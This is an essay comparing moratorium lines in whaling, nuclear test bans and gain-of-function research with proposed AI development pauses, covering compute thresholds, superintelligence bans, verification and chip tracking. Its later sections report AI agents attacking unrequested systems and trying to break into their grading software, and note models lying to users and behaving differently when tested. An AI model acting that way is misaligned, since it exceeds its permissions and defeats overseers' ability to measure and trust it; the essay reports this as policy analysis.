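The whaling moratorium is one paragraph in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018). It sets the catch limit for killing whales "for commercial purposes" at zero. The commission committed to assessing the effects by 1990 and considering other limits, but the limits were still zero in 2018.

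The number is very clear, but the commission never defined "commercial purposes" in the Schedule. It defined other terms precisely. For example, a female sperm whale counts as lactating if her milk gland is at least 10 centimetres thick, measured to the nearest centimetre.

The gap mattered because Article VIII of the 1946 convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946). The government sets the number and the conditions itself, and the hunt is exempt from the rest of the convention. While commercial whaling was legal, few whalers needed such a permit. After the moratorium began, a country bound by the zero limit could use one to keep its fleet whaling.

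Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in stages in 1987 and 1988, and began hunting in the Antarctic under research permits. The meat went on sale. In 2014, after Japan had been issuing permits for more than 25 years, the International Court of Justice ruled that those for its second Antarctic programme were not for purposes of scientific research. A dead whale doesn't show why it was killed, so the court had to examine the design of the research, including its sample sizes.

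The International Whaling Commission controlled the exemption for Indigenous hunters more tightly than the one for research, under which the government issuing the permits sets its own cap. The commission allowed Indigenous hunters to land at most 392 bowhead whales from the stock off Alaska and eastern Russia between 2019 and 2025, and only for local consumption.

Even an exact definition does not bind a country that rejects it. Norway and Russia kept their objections to the moratorium on commercial whaling, so its zero catch limit does not apply to them. Iceland rejoined the whaling convention in 2002 with a reservation about the moratorium, and eighteen governments objected to that reservation.

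#### Nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground weapon tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries also wanted to allow explosions for peaceful uses such as excavation, but a peaceful device and a weapon use essentially the same technology, according to the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty*. Negotiators therefore applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions in a companion treaty, as the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explains. An exemption would have created the kind of loophole that research permits left in the whaling rules.

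The yield was difficult to measure. Each country could record the other's tests with seismometers, but the strength of the signal from an explosion of a given size depends on the rock and how much water it holds. If an estimate can be a third too high, a legal test of 120 kilotons may look like one of 160. To avoid being falsely accused, a country would have to keep its tests below about 112 kilotons.

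FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* describes how the two governments dealt with this. They agreed to exchange data on the geology of their test sites, and on the yields of some tests so that each side could calibrate its instruments. They also reached an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States said it would review each breach in case it was part of a deliberate attempt to exceed the limit.

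These arrangements did not prevent a long dispute. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high, because seismic waves lose less energy in the rock beneath the main Soviet site than beneath Nevada.

Both countries had said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, after new talks and joint experiments to measure yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with making ratification possible. The final rules added on-site inspection for planned yields above 35 kilotons. Above 50 kilotons, they provided for a second method that measures the shock wave in the ground near the explosion. Both checks start far below the 150-kiloton limit, so a test near it would get close scrutiny even if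 it turned out larger than planned.

#### Research on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2012, two laboratories reported that they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. After safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for part of the field.

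The pause covered projects that one could reasonably expect to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. It excluded most studies of naturally occurring viruses. An agency head could grant an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

Researchers often do an experiment to find out what a mutation will do, so nobody can be sure beforehand which side of this line it falls on. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might be covered and asked the scientists in charge to assess their own work. The U.S. Government's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014) left unclear cases to the agency funding the research.

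NIH soon made exceptions to the pause. KPBS (2014) reported in December that Matthew Frieman's team at the University of Maryland could continue its mouse experiments with MERS, while Ron Fouchier's bird flu laboratory in the Netherlands was still under stop-work orders. By the end, the pause had halted 21 projects and NIH had made exceptions that funded ten, according to Infowarrior's *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a repost of a newspaper report.

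The hardest case was a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. A federal audit, *NIH and EcoHealth Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards*, describes what happened. In May 2016 NIH's infectious disease institute told EcoHealth that its work might fall under the pause. In July, after hearing from EcoHealth, the institute decided that the work did not, but required EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than expected. By 2018 EcoHealth had to report if an altered virus showed a more than tenfold increase in growth over the natural virus.

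EcoHealth submitted a progress report nearly two years late, in August 2021, and NIH concluded that one experiment had passed the trigger. EcoHealth replied that it had already reported the experiment in its previous year's report. The auditors agreed with NIH that this was not immediate notice, but found no evidence that NIH had explained how to give such notice or how quickly. The duty to notify NIH was therefore still vague, even though the trigger was a clear number. The auditors took no position on whether the work was gain-of-function research.

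The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that some people think the pause should have covered the project. The project's defenders answer that the altered viruses were no more transmissible than the original, because the original could already infect human cells. NIH (2021) gave a different reason for leaving the work outside the rules that replaced the pause, saying the bat viruses "had not been shown to infect humans". It added that they were genetically very distant from the virus that causes Covid-19.

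The pause on gain-of-function research gave officials time to develop a better definition, as the Singapore standstill was meant to do. The pause applied to research that made a virus either more harmful or more transmissible. The draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), by the federal advisory board NSABB, proposed extra review only for work that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The government had hoped to finish in less than a year, but the pause lasted three years and two months.

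Its replacement also had weak points. Scientists had to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out that they could always pass this test by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether one particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets.

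### The case against a sharp line

With a precise rule, people know what they may do as well as what they may not. The Singapore companies and campaigners described their method as a way to identify "degraded areas suitable for plantation development" as well as forest to protect. A grower can therefore plant every hectare of scrub on the map and call its oil deforestation-free, even where forest would have grown back. Similarly, under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), officials could help researchers redirect a proposal to experiments that the pause did not cover.

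The test ban negotiators tried to avoid implying that explosions below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit were acceptable. PNND's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* summarises two further duties, to keep the number of tests to a minimum and to continue negotiating towards an end to all of them. Nobody could measure compliance with "a minimum", but the wording made it harder for either government to argue that any test below the limit was acceptable under the treaty.

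Companies may also operate as close to a sharp limit as they can. This matters less when the permitted activity is much safer than the prohibited one. During the funding pause, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin studied flu mutations in a system without live virus, and planned to test them on the virus itself once the pause ended. The work stayed just within the rules, but it was much safer than the work the team had put off. In palm oil, the difference in harm is often small. A small patch of forest 210 metres from a large block is worth almost as much to wildlife as one at 190 metres, yet the method may let a company clear the first and not the second.

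A precise definition can also split a coalition. In 2010 Nestlé, Greenpeace and GAR could all support protecting "high carbon" forest, partly because nobody had worked out how many hectares that meant. Once the founders set the threshold at 35 tonnes, other growers could estimate how much land they would lose. Five of them then funded a rival definition, and two years of argument followed.

The growers and campaigners had disagreed before that too, but the vague wording hid it while companies went on clearing land that others thought they had promised to keep. The vagueness was useful for starting talks, and specifying a tonnage of carbon in the first letter to suppliers might well have ended them. But a grower that leaves land unplanted because its rivals have made a vague promise may later find that those rivals never meant to protect the same kind of forest.

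## Where would an AI pause draw its line, and could it be checked?

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of AI development. They had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Palm oil companies had likewise promised to protect forest before they agreed on which forest the promise covered.

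The endorsements followed *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Others do want to halt some training, and since 2023 they have proposed very different rules for which training to halt.

### A named model

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause but gave no measure of power. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the amount of computing used to train it, so a rival could not tell in advance whether its next model would break the pause.

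The campaign group PauseAI (2024) counts a general-purpose system as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its developer should expect it to outperform GPT-4. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as software that reads scans for cancer. Outside estimates put GPT-4's own training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is already above the threshold for systems more powerful than GPT-4.

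A later version, PauseAI (2025), refers to "the most powerful general AI systems" instead. That wording can't go out of date as GPT-4 did, but it could cover the top three systems or the top thirty.

### An amount of computing

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training, which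 is further training of a finished model.

Other drafts are far looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which specify compute limits. The outright bans in those four begin at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP, so the loosest limit is a thousand times the strictest. The rival thresholds in palm oil, 35 and 75 tonnes of carbon per hectare, differed by a factor of about two.

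Two laws already use compute thresholds, but they impose duties on developers rather than forbidding them to train larger models. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. MIRI's ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold.

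### Superintelligence and its warning signs

The October 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely. The sentence calling for the ban does not define superintelligence or specify who would judge when the conditions are met.

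Scher and colleagues at MIRI define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by US legislators Sanders and Casar of their September 2026 bill, sets a much lower threshold. It includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. A system that equalled skilled people at thirty office jobs out of forty could count as superintelligent under the bill while falling far short of MIRI's definition.

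An existing AI model may meet the lower bar. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the two legislators announced their plan, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term generally means AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, OpenAI had just started selling a model that the bill would make it a crime to develop, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

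The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. These are more concrete than superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues report that current models already lie to their users, so the ban on deceptive systems, read literally, could cover models in everyday use. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

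The bill would pause "advanced" AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Seven companies agreed to a similar pause in Singapore in 2014, but theirs stopped all clearing for plantations. The legislators' summary does not say what makes AI development advanced, so companies could dispute which work the pause covers, as well as the final rules.

A different approach is to regulate conduct. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign from September 2025, asked governments to prohibit "specific AI uses and behaviors". Such a rule can be very clear about a particular act, such as letting a model launch nuclear weapons, but it doesn't limit how capable a model may become.

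### Using AI to build AI

By autumn 2026, several proposals concerned recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build the next generation of models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute wanted countries to press companies to limit it immediately, backing an earlier call by the UN's human rights chief (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). Representative Ro Khanna plans a US bill that would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

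A line is hard to draw because AI companies have used AI in their own research for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause but proposes a speed limit on this kind of research. He describes a spectrum from a model writing code to filter training data to models building their successors without any human involvement or understanding. To divide the two, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones.

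The rule's effect then depends on how "significantly" is defined. Suppose a company releases ten versions, each 5 percent better than the last by some agreed measure. No single step looks significant, but the tenth version is 63 percent better than the starting point. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming that it applies to every incremental improvement. If small steps are exempt, the delay would presumably be shorter.

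### A building

Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a physical line six months before his superintelligence bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes certain laws. A site counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that receive at least 20 kilowatts each. It also counts, however much power it draws, if it develops or runs AI models "at scale".

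An inspector could apply most of this definition using an electricity contract and a floor plan. But a company could keep training larger models in existing data centres, so the bill would not by itself pause AI development.

The lines differ in what an inspector would have to find out, and in how early.

| Line | What an inspector must establish | Earliest reliable answer |
|---|---|---|
| More powerful than GPT-4 | How the new model performs beside GPT-4 | After much of the training |
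| 10²⁴ FLOP | Number of chips, their speed and running time | Before training |
| Superintelligence or its precursors | What the model can do, or could do after modification | After training, if then |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Whether staff used a new model to improve the next one | While they are doing it |
| 20-megawatt data centre | Power supply, racks and cooling | During planning |

### One training run, worked through

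A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common formula gives the approximate compute for training it:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process a token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

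| Limit | Where it applies | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban in MIRI's draft treaty | 3.3 times the limit |
| 10²⁵ | Ban proposed by PauseAI; duties under the EU's AI Act | 33% of the limit |
| 10²⁶ | Duties under SB 53 | 3% of the limit |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in the two loosest drafts | 0.3% of the limit |

To stay within MIRI's limit, DeepSeek would have had to stop after about 4.5 trillion tokens, less than a third of the total.

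A legal text would have to specify which parameters count. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put DeepSeek-V3 over PauseAI's limit instead of well under it. The lower figure is correct, because parameters that the model skips add no computation. An inspector could confirm it from the hardware. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, which gives the lower figure if each chip averaged 330 trillion operations a second, about a third of its top speed.

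### What a fixed limit lets through

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, describes compute as a "proxy for the model's capabilities", much as tree carbon is a proxy for the condition of a forest. More compute generally produces a more capable model when developers use the same methods and data, but methods improve, which makes compute a less reliable proxy.

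*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table shows how much a run at a fixed limit would gain at those rates, as a multiple of the compute that the original methods would have needed.

| Time since the limit was set | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
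|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 3 years | 6 | 23 | 147 |
| 5 years | 20 | 181 | 4,096 |

After three years at the middle rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the original methods, slightly more compute than GPT-4 is estimated to have used. DeepSeek-V3 is an example of this trend. Less than two years after the original GPT-4, it beat that model on common tests with roughly a sixth of the compute.

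The rate could now be higher. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. But a low limit may hold better than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain came from one design change, the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. It also found that progress for small models had been far slower than researchers had assumed.

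Post-training is a bigger problem for a limit on total compute. DeepSeek made its R1 model from V3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The score on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 39 to 80 percent. DeepSeek put the extra training at about 147,000 chip-hours, around 5 percent of what V3 had taken. If the chips ran at 20 to 40 percent of their top speed, that is between 1 and 2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to MIRI's separate limit for post-training.

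Even this estimate depends on what is counted. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating attempted answers, the same work they do for customers. A developer who counted only the computation used to adjust the model would report a much lower figure.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, needs less compute still. DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, and it scored 73 percent on the same competition. If each example had 10,000 tokens and the model saw it twice, the training took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's treaty would require monitoring. Creating R1 and the existing smaller model each took far more compute, so a limit imposed early enough would have prevented this, but it can't remove models that people have already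 downloaded.

A limit on training also doesn't count the compute that people use to run a model. In a forum comment on PauseAI, Tan objected that gains increasingly come from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model the size of V3 uses about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as much to write 100,000. Two of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cover some of this compute, because they also cap a system's speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second.

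Lifland's estimates suggest that stopping large training runs would do little to delay dangerous capabilities if other research and development continued. In his group's model, delaying one main training run by six weeks under those conditions would put off such capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

### Can the limit follow the technology?

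Defenders of compute limits can fairly reply that officials can lower a limit as methods improve and can apply it before a model exists. A developer has to reserve chips and choose the amount of data before training, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use, though it doesn't yet know exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

Several proposals allow for changes to their limits. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* asks for limits that fall over time to account for better algorithms. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit for the same reason, or raise it if developers could give very strong guarantees of safety. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the treaty takes effect.

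Lowering the limit would make it harder to enforce. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, officials would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in about four and a half years to keep up. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings, and that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The exemption for small clusters would therefore have to shrink along with the limit, and inspectors would eventually have to count chips in university departments and small companies. PauseAI expects that consumer hardware may eventually be enough to train the models a pause is meant to prevent.

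Scher and colleagues would slow this down by also prohibiting research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Their compute limit would then rely partly on a research ban, which is much harder to define than the limit itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance with such a ban but deliberately takes no position on which research it should cover.

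### Finding the chips

Satellites can show a large data centre under construction, along with its cooling plant and power lines. How useful this is depends on where the pause sets its limit. The next table assumes that each H100 averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Power (megawatts) |
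|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 |

A 450-megawatt site is about as hard to hide as a power station, but a half-megawatt site could fit on one floor of an office building. These power figures will fall as newer chips do more work per watt. The data centre bill's 20 megawatts would supply about 14,000 H100s, enough to exceed MIRI's limit in two days. Loose limits are easier to verify because breaking them takes a larger site, while strict limits leave a larger margin for error about what is dangerous.

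For smaller sites, inspectors would need records of the chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a treaty organisation could count new ones as they leave the factory. Chips already in use are harder to find, so Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, power data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their study, treat hidden computing capacity as the deciding problem and list the point at which each method of finding it fails.

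Sales records won't reveal a cluster if someone smuggles the chips or lies about the buyer, and power data won't reveal one that shares a building with a factory. Whistleblowers need to know what the project is and have somewhere safe to report it. Using several methods helps because a secret project has to evade all of them, though a government hiding its own project could interfere with most of them at once.

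### Looking inside the data centre

Inspectors would have to check how chips are used as well as where they are, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and MIRI's treaty would permit the second. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later do some of the checking. Brakel wants governments to invest more in this technology so that it is ready for a future agreement between the United States and China. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that harmless and dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart, and that some of the verification methods might not work.

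Checking limits on how companies use AI in research requires people inside those companies. Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. He calls this the key step for making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators. Khanna's bill would put independent auditors who report directly to the new agency in every frontier laboratory.

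Evaluators like these could read logs and ask engineers whether they had used a new model during its waiting period. The evaluators would still have to decide what counts as improving a future model. An engineer might ask the new model to fix slow code used throughout the company, including in training. Amodei treats much of that work as unremarkable, but thousands of such fixes could add up to faster progress.

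The tools for drawing and checking such a line are still immature. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace progress across the industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

### How far can anyone trust a test of a model?

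Bans on superintelligence or its precursors depend on evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and record what it can do. These tests can prove that a model has an ability, but they are weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a model that fails might succeed with better instructions, extra tools or a little more training. Sanders and Casar recognise this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human performance, but testers would then have to judge every plausible modification.

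A model may also tamper with the grading of its test, which would make a high or harmless-looking score unreliable. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the software that was grading them.

Even supporters of testing want other measures alongside it. PauseAI warns that evaluations alone are not enough, and Amodei wants embedded evaluators to help assess a company's training process as well as its finished models.

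Because tests can be inconclusive, it matters a lot who has the burden of proof. PauseAI would allow training beyond its limit only if developers can guarantee safety, so an inconclusive test would stop them. If a government instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, the same test would let them continue. Lifland thinks the present science of risk assessment leaves regulators unable to avoid contested judgement calls about blocking models, but he still prefers that governments have the power to make them. To slow research, he favours capping the compute companies use for AI research and development, which inspectors could at least measure.

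### The comparison with forest

Satellite images show where forest has been cleared, though outsiders need a map to tell whether the clearing was allowed. A finished AI training run leaves no such visible evidence. The file containing DeepSeek-V3's parameters would fit on a single portable drive, and the chips used to train it could be used to serve customers the next day.

The forest proxy is also more stable than the compute proxy. The average carbon in Kalimantan's scrub and young regenerating forest should be much the same in ten years, while the ability developers can get from 10²⁴ FLOP changes every year. The palm oil method's founders eventually classified land by vegetation type and used carbon to check the classification. The closest equivalent in AI law is in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities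 or reach.

A palm oil company hires its own assessors, and a licensing scheme reviews their work. Under the EU and Californian laws, an AI developer first calculates its own compute. The auditors in Khanna's bill would answer to the government, which should make them more independent than the palm oil assessors, as long as developers can't choose their own auditors.

Small actors get easier treatment in both fields. Farmers can use a simpler toolkit than companies, and a plantation may often clear small, isolated patches of forest. The losses from small clearings only add up, whereas small computing clusters can combine into a single large training run. Twenty clusters of 16 chips, each legal by itself under MIRI's draft, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days if they could train one model together without losing speed over the network. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research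 that would make their treaty harder to verify, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives decentralised training as an example.

Who can change the line matters as much for an AI pause as it did for the RSPO, whose committee replaced a definition that the full membership had adopted. MIRI's treaty would put an executive council in charge, at first with only the United States and China as members, because a small council can react quickly to a new algorithm. If both governments wanted to resume, they could also raise the limit quickly. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially. The 2025 superintelligence statement is harder to change quietly because its conditions are scientific consensus and public support, but it would also be hard to tell when those had been met.

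### Where the comparison fails

The people who drew the forest line could check their provisional threshold against measured plots and move it if it was wrong. Nobody can calibrate a limit on superintelligence this way without building the thing the limit is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities.

An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and its developer can train it to do well on a known test. Trees don't respond to measurement, so a surveyor who returns to a plot with the same tape will get nearly the same result.

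The largest difference is in the harm a missed violation does. If inspectors overlook 20 hectares of clearing, only those 20 hectares are lost, and a year later they can still measure the clearing from old images and order the company to restore some forest. A model trained in secret can be copied within hours, and no order can reliably recover every copy. A check that catches 86 percent of violations would protect most of a forest, but if inspectors had an independent 86 percent chance of catching each of ten secret training runs, they would have only a 22 percent chance of catching all ten. They would also have to catch each run before it finished, which at MIRI's limit could mean finding 320 chips within 90 days.
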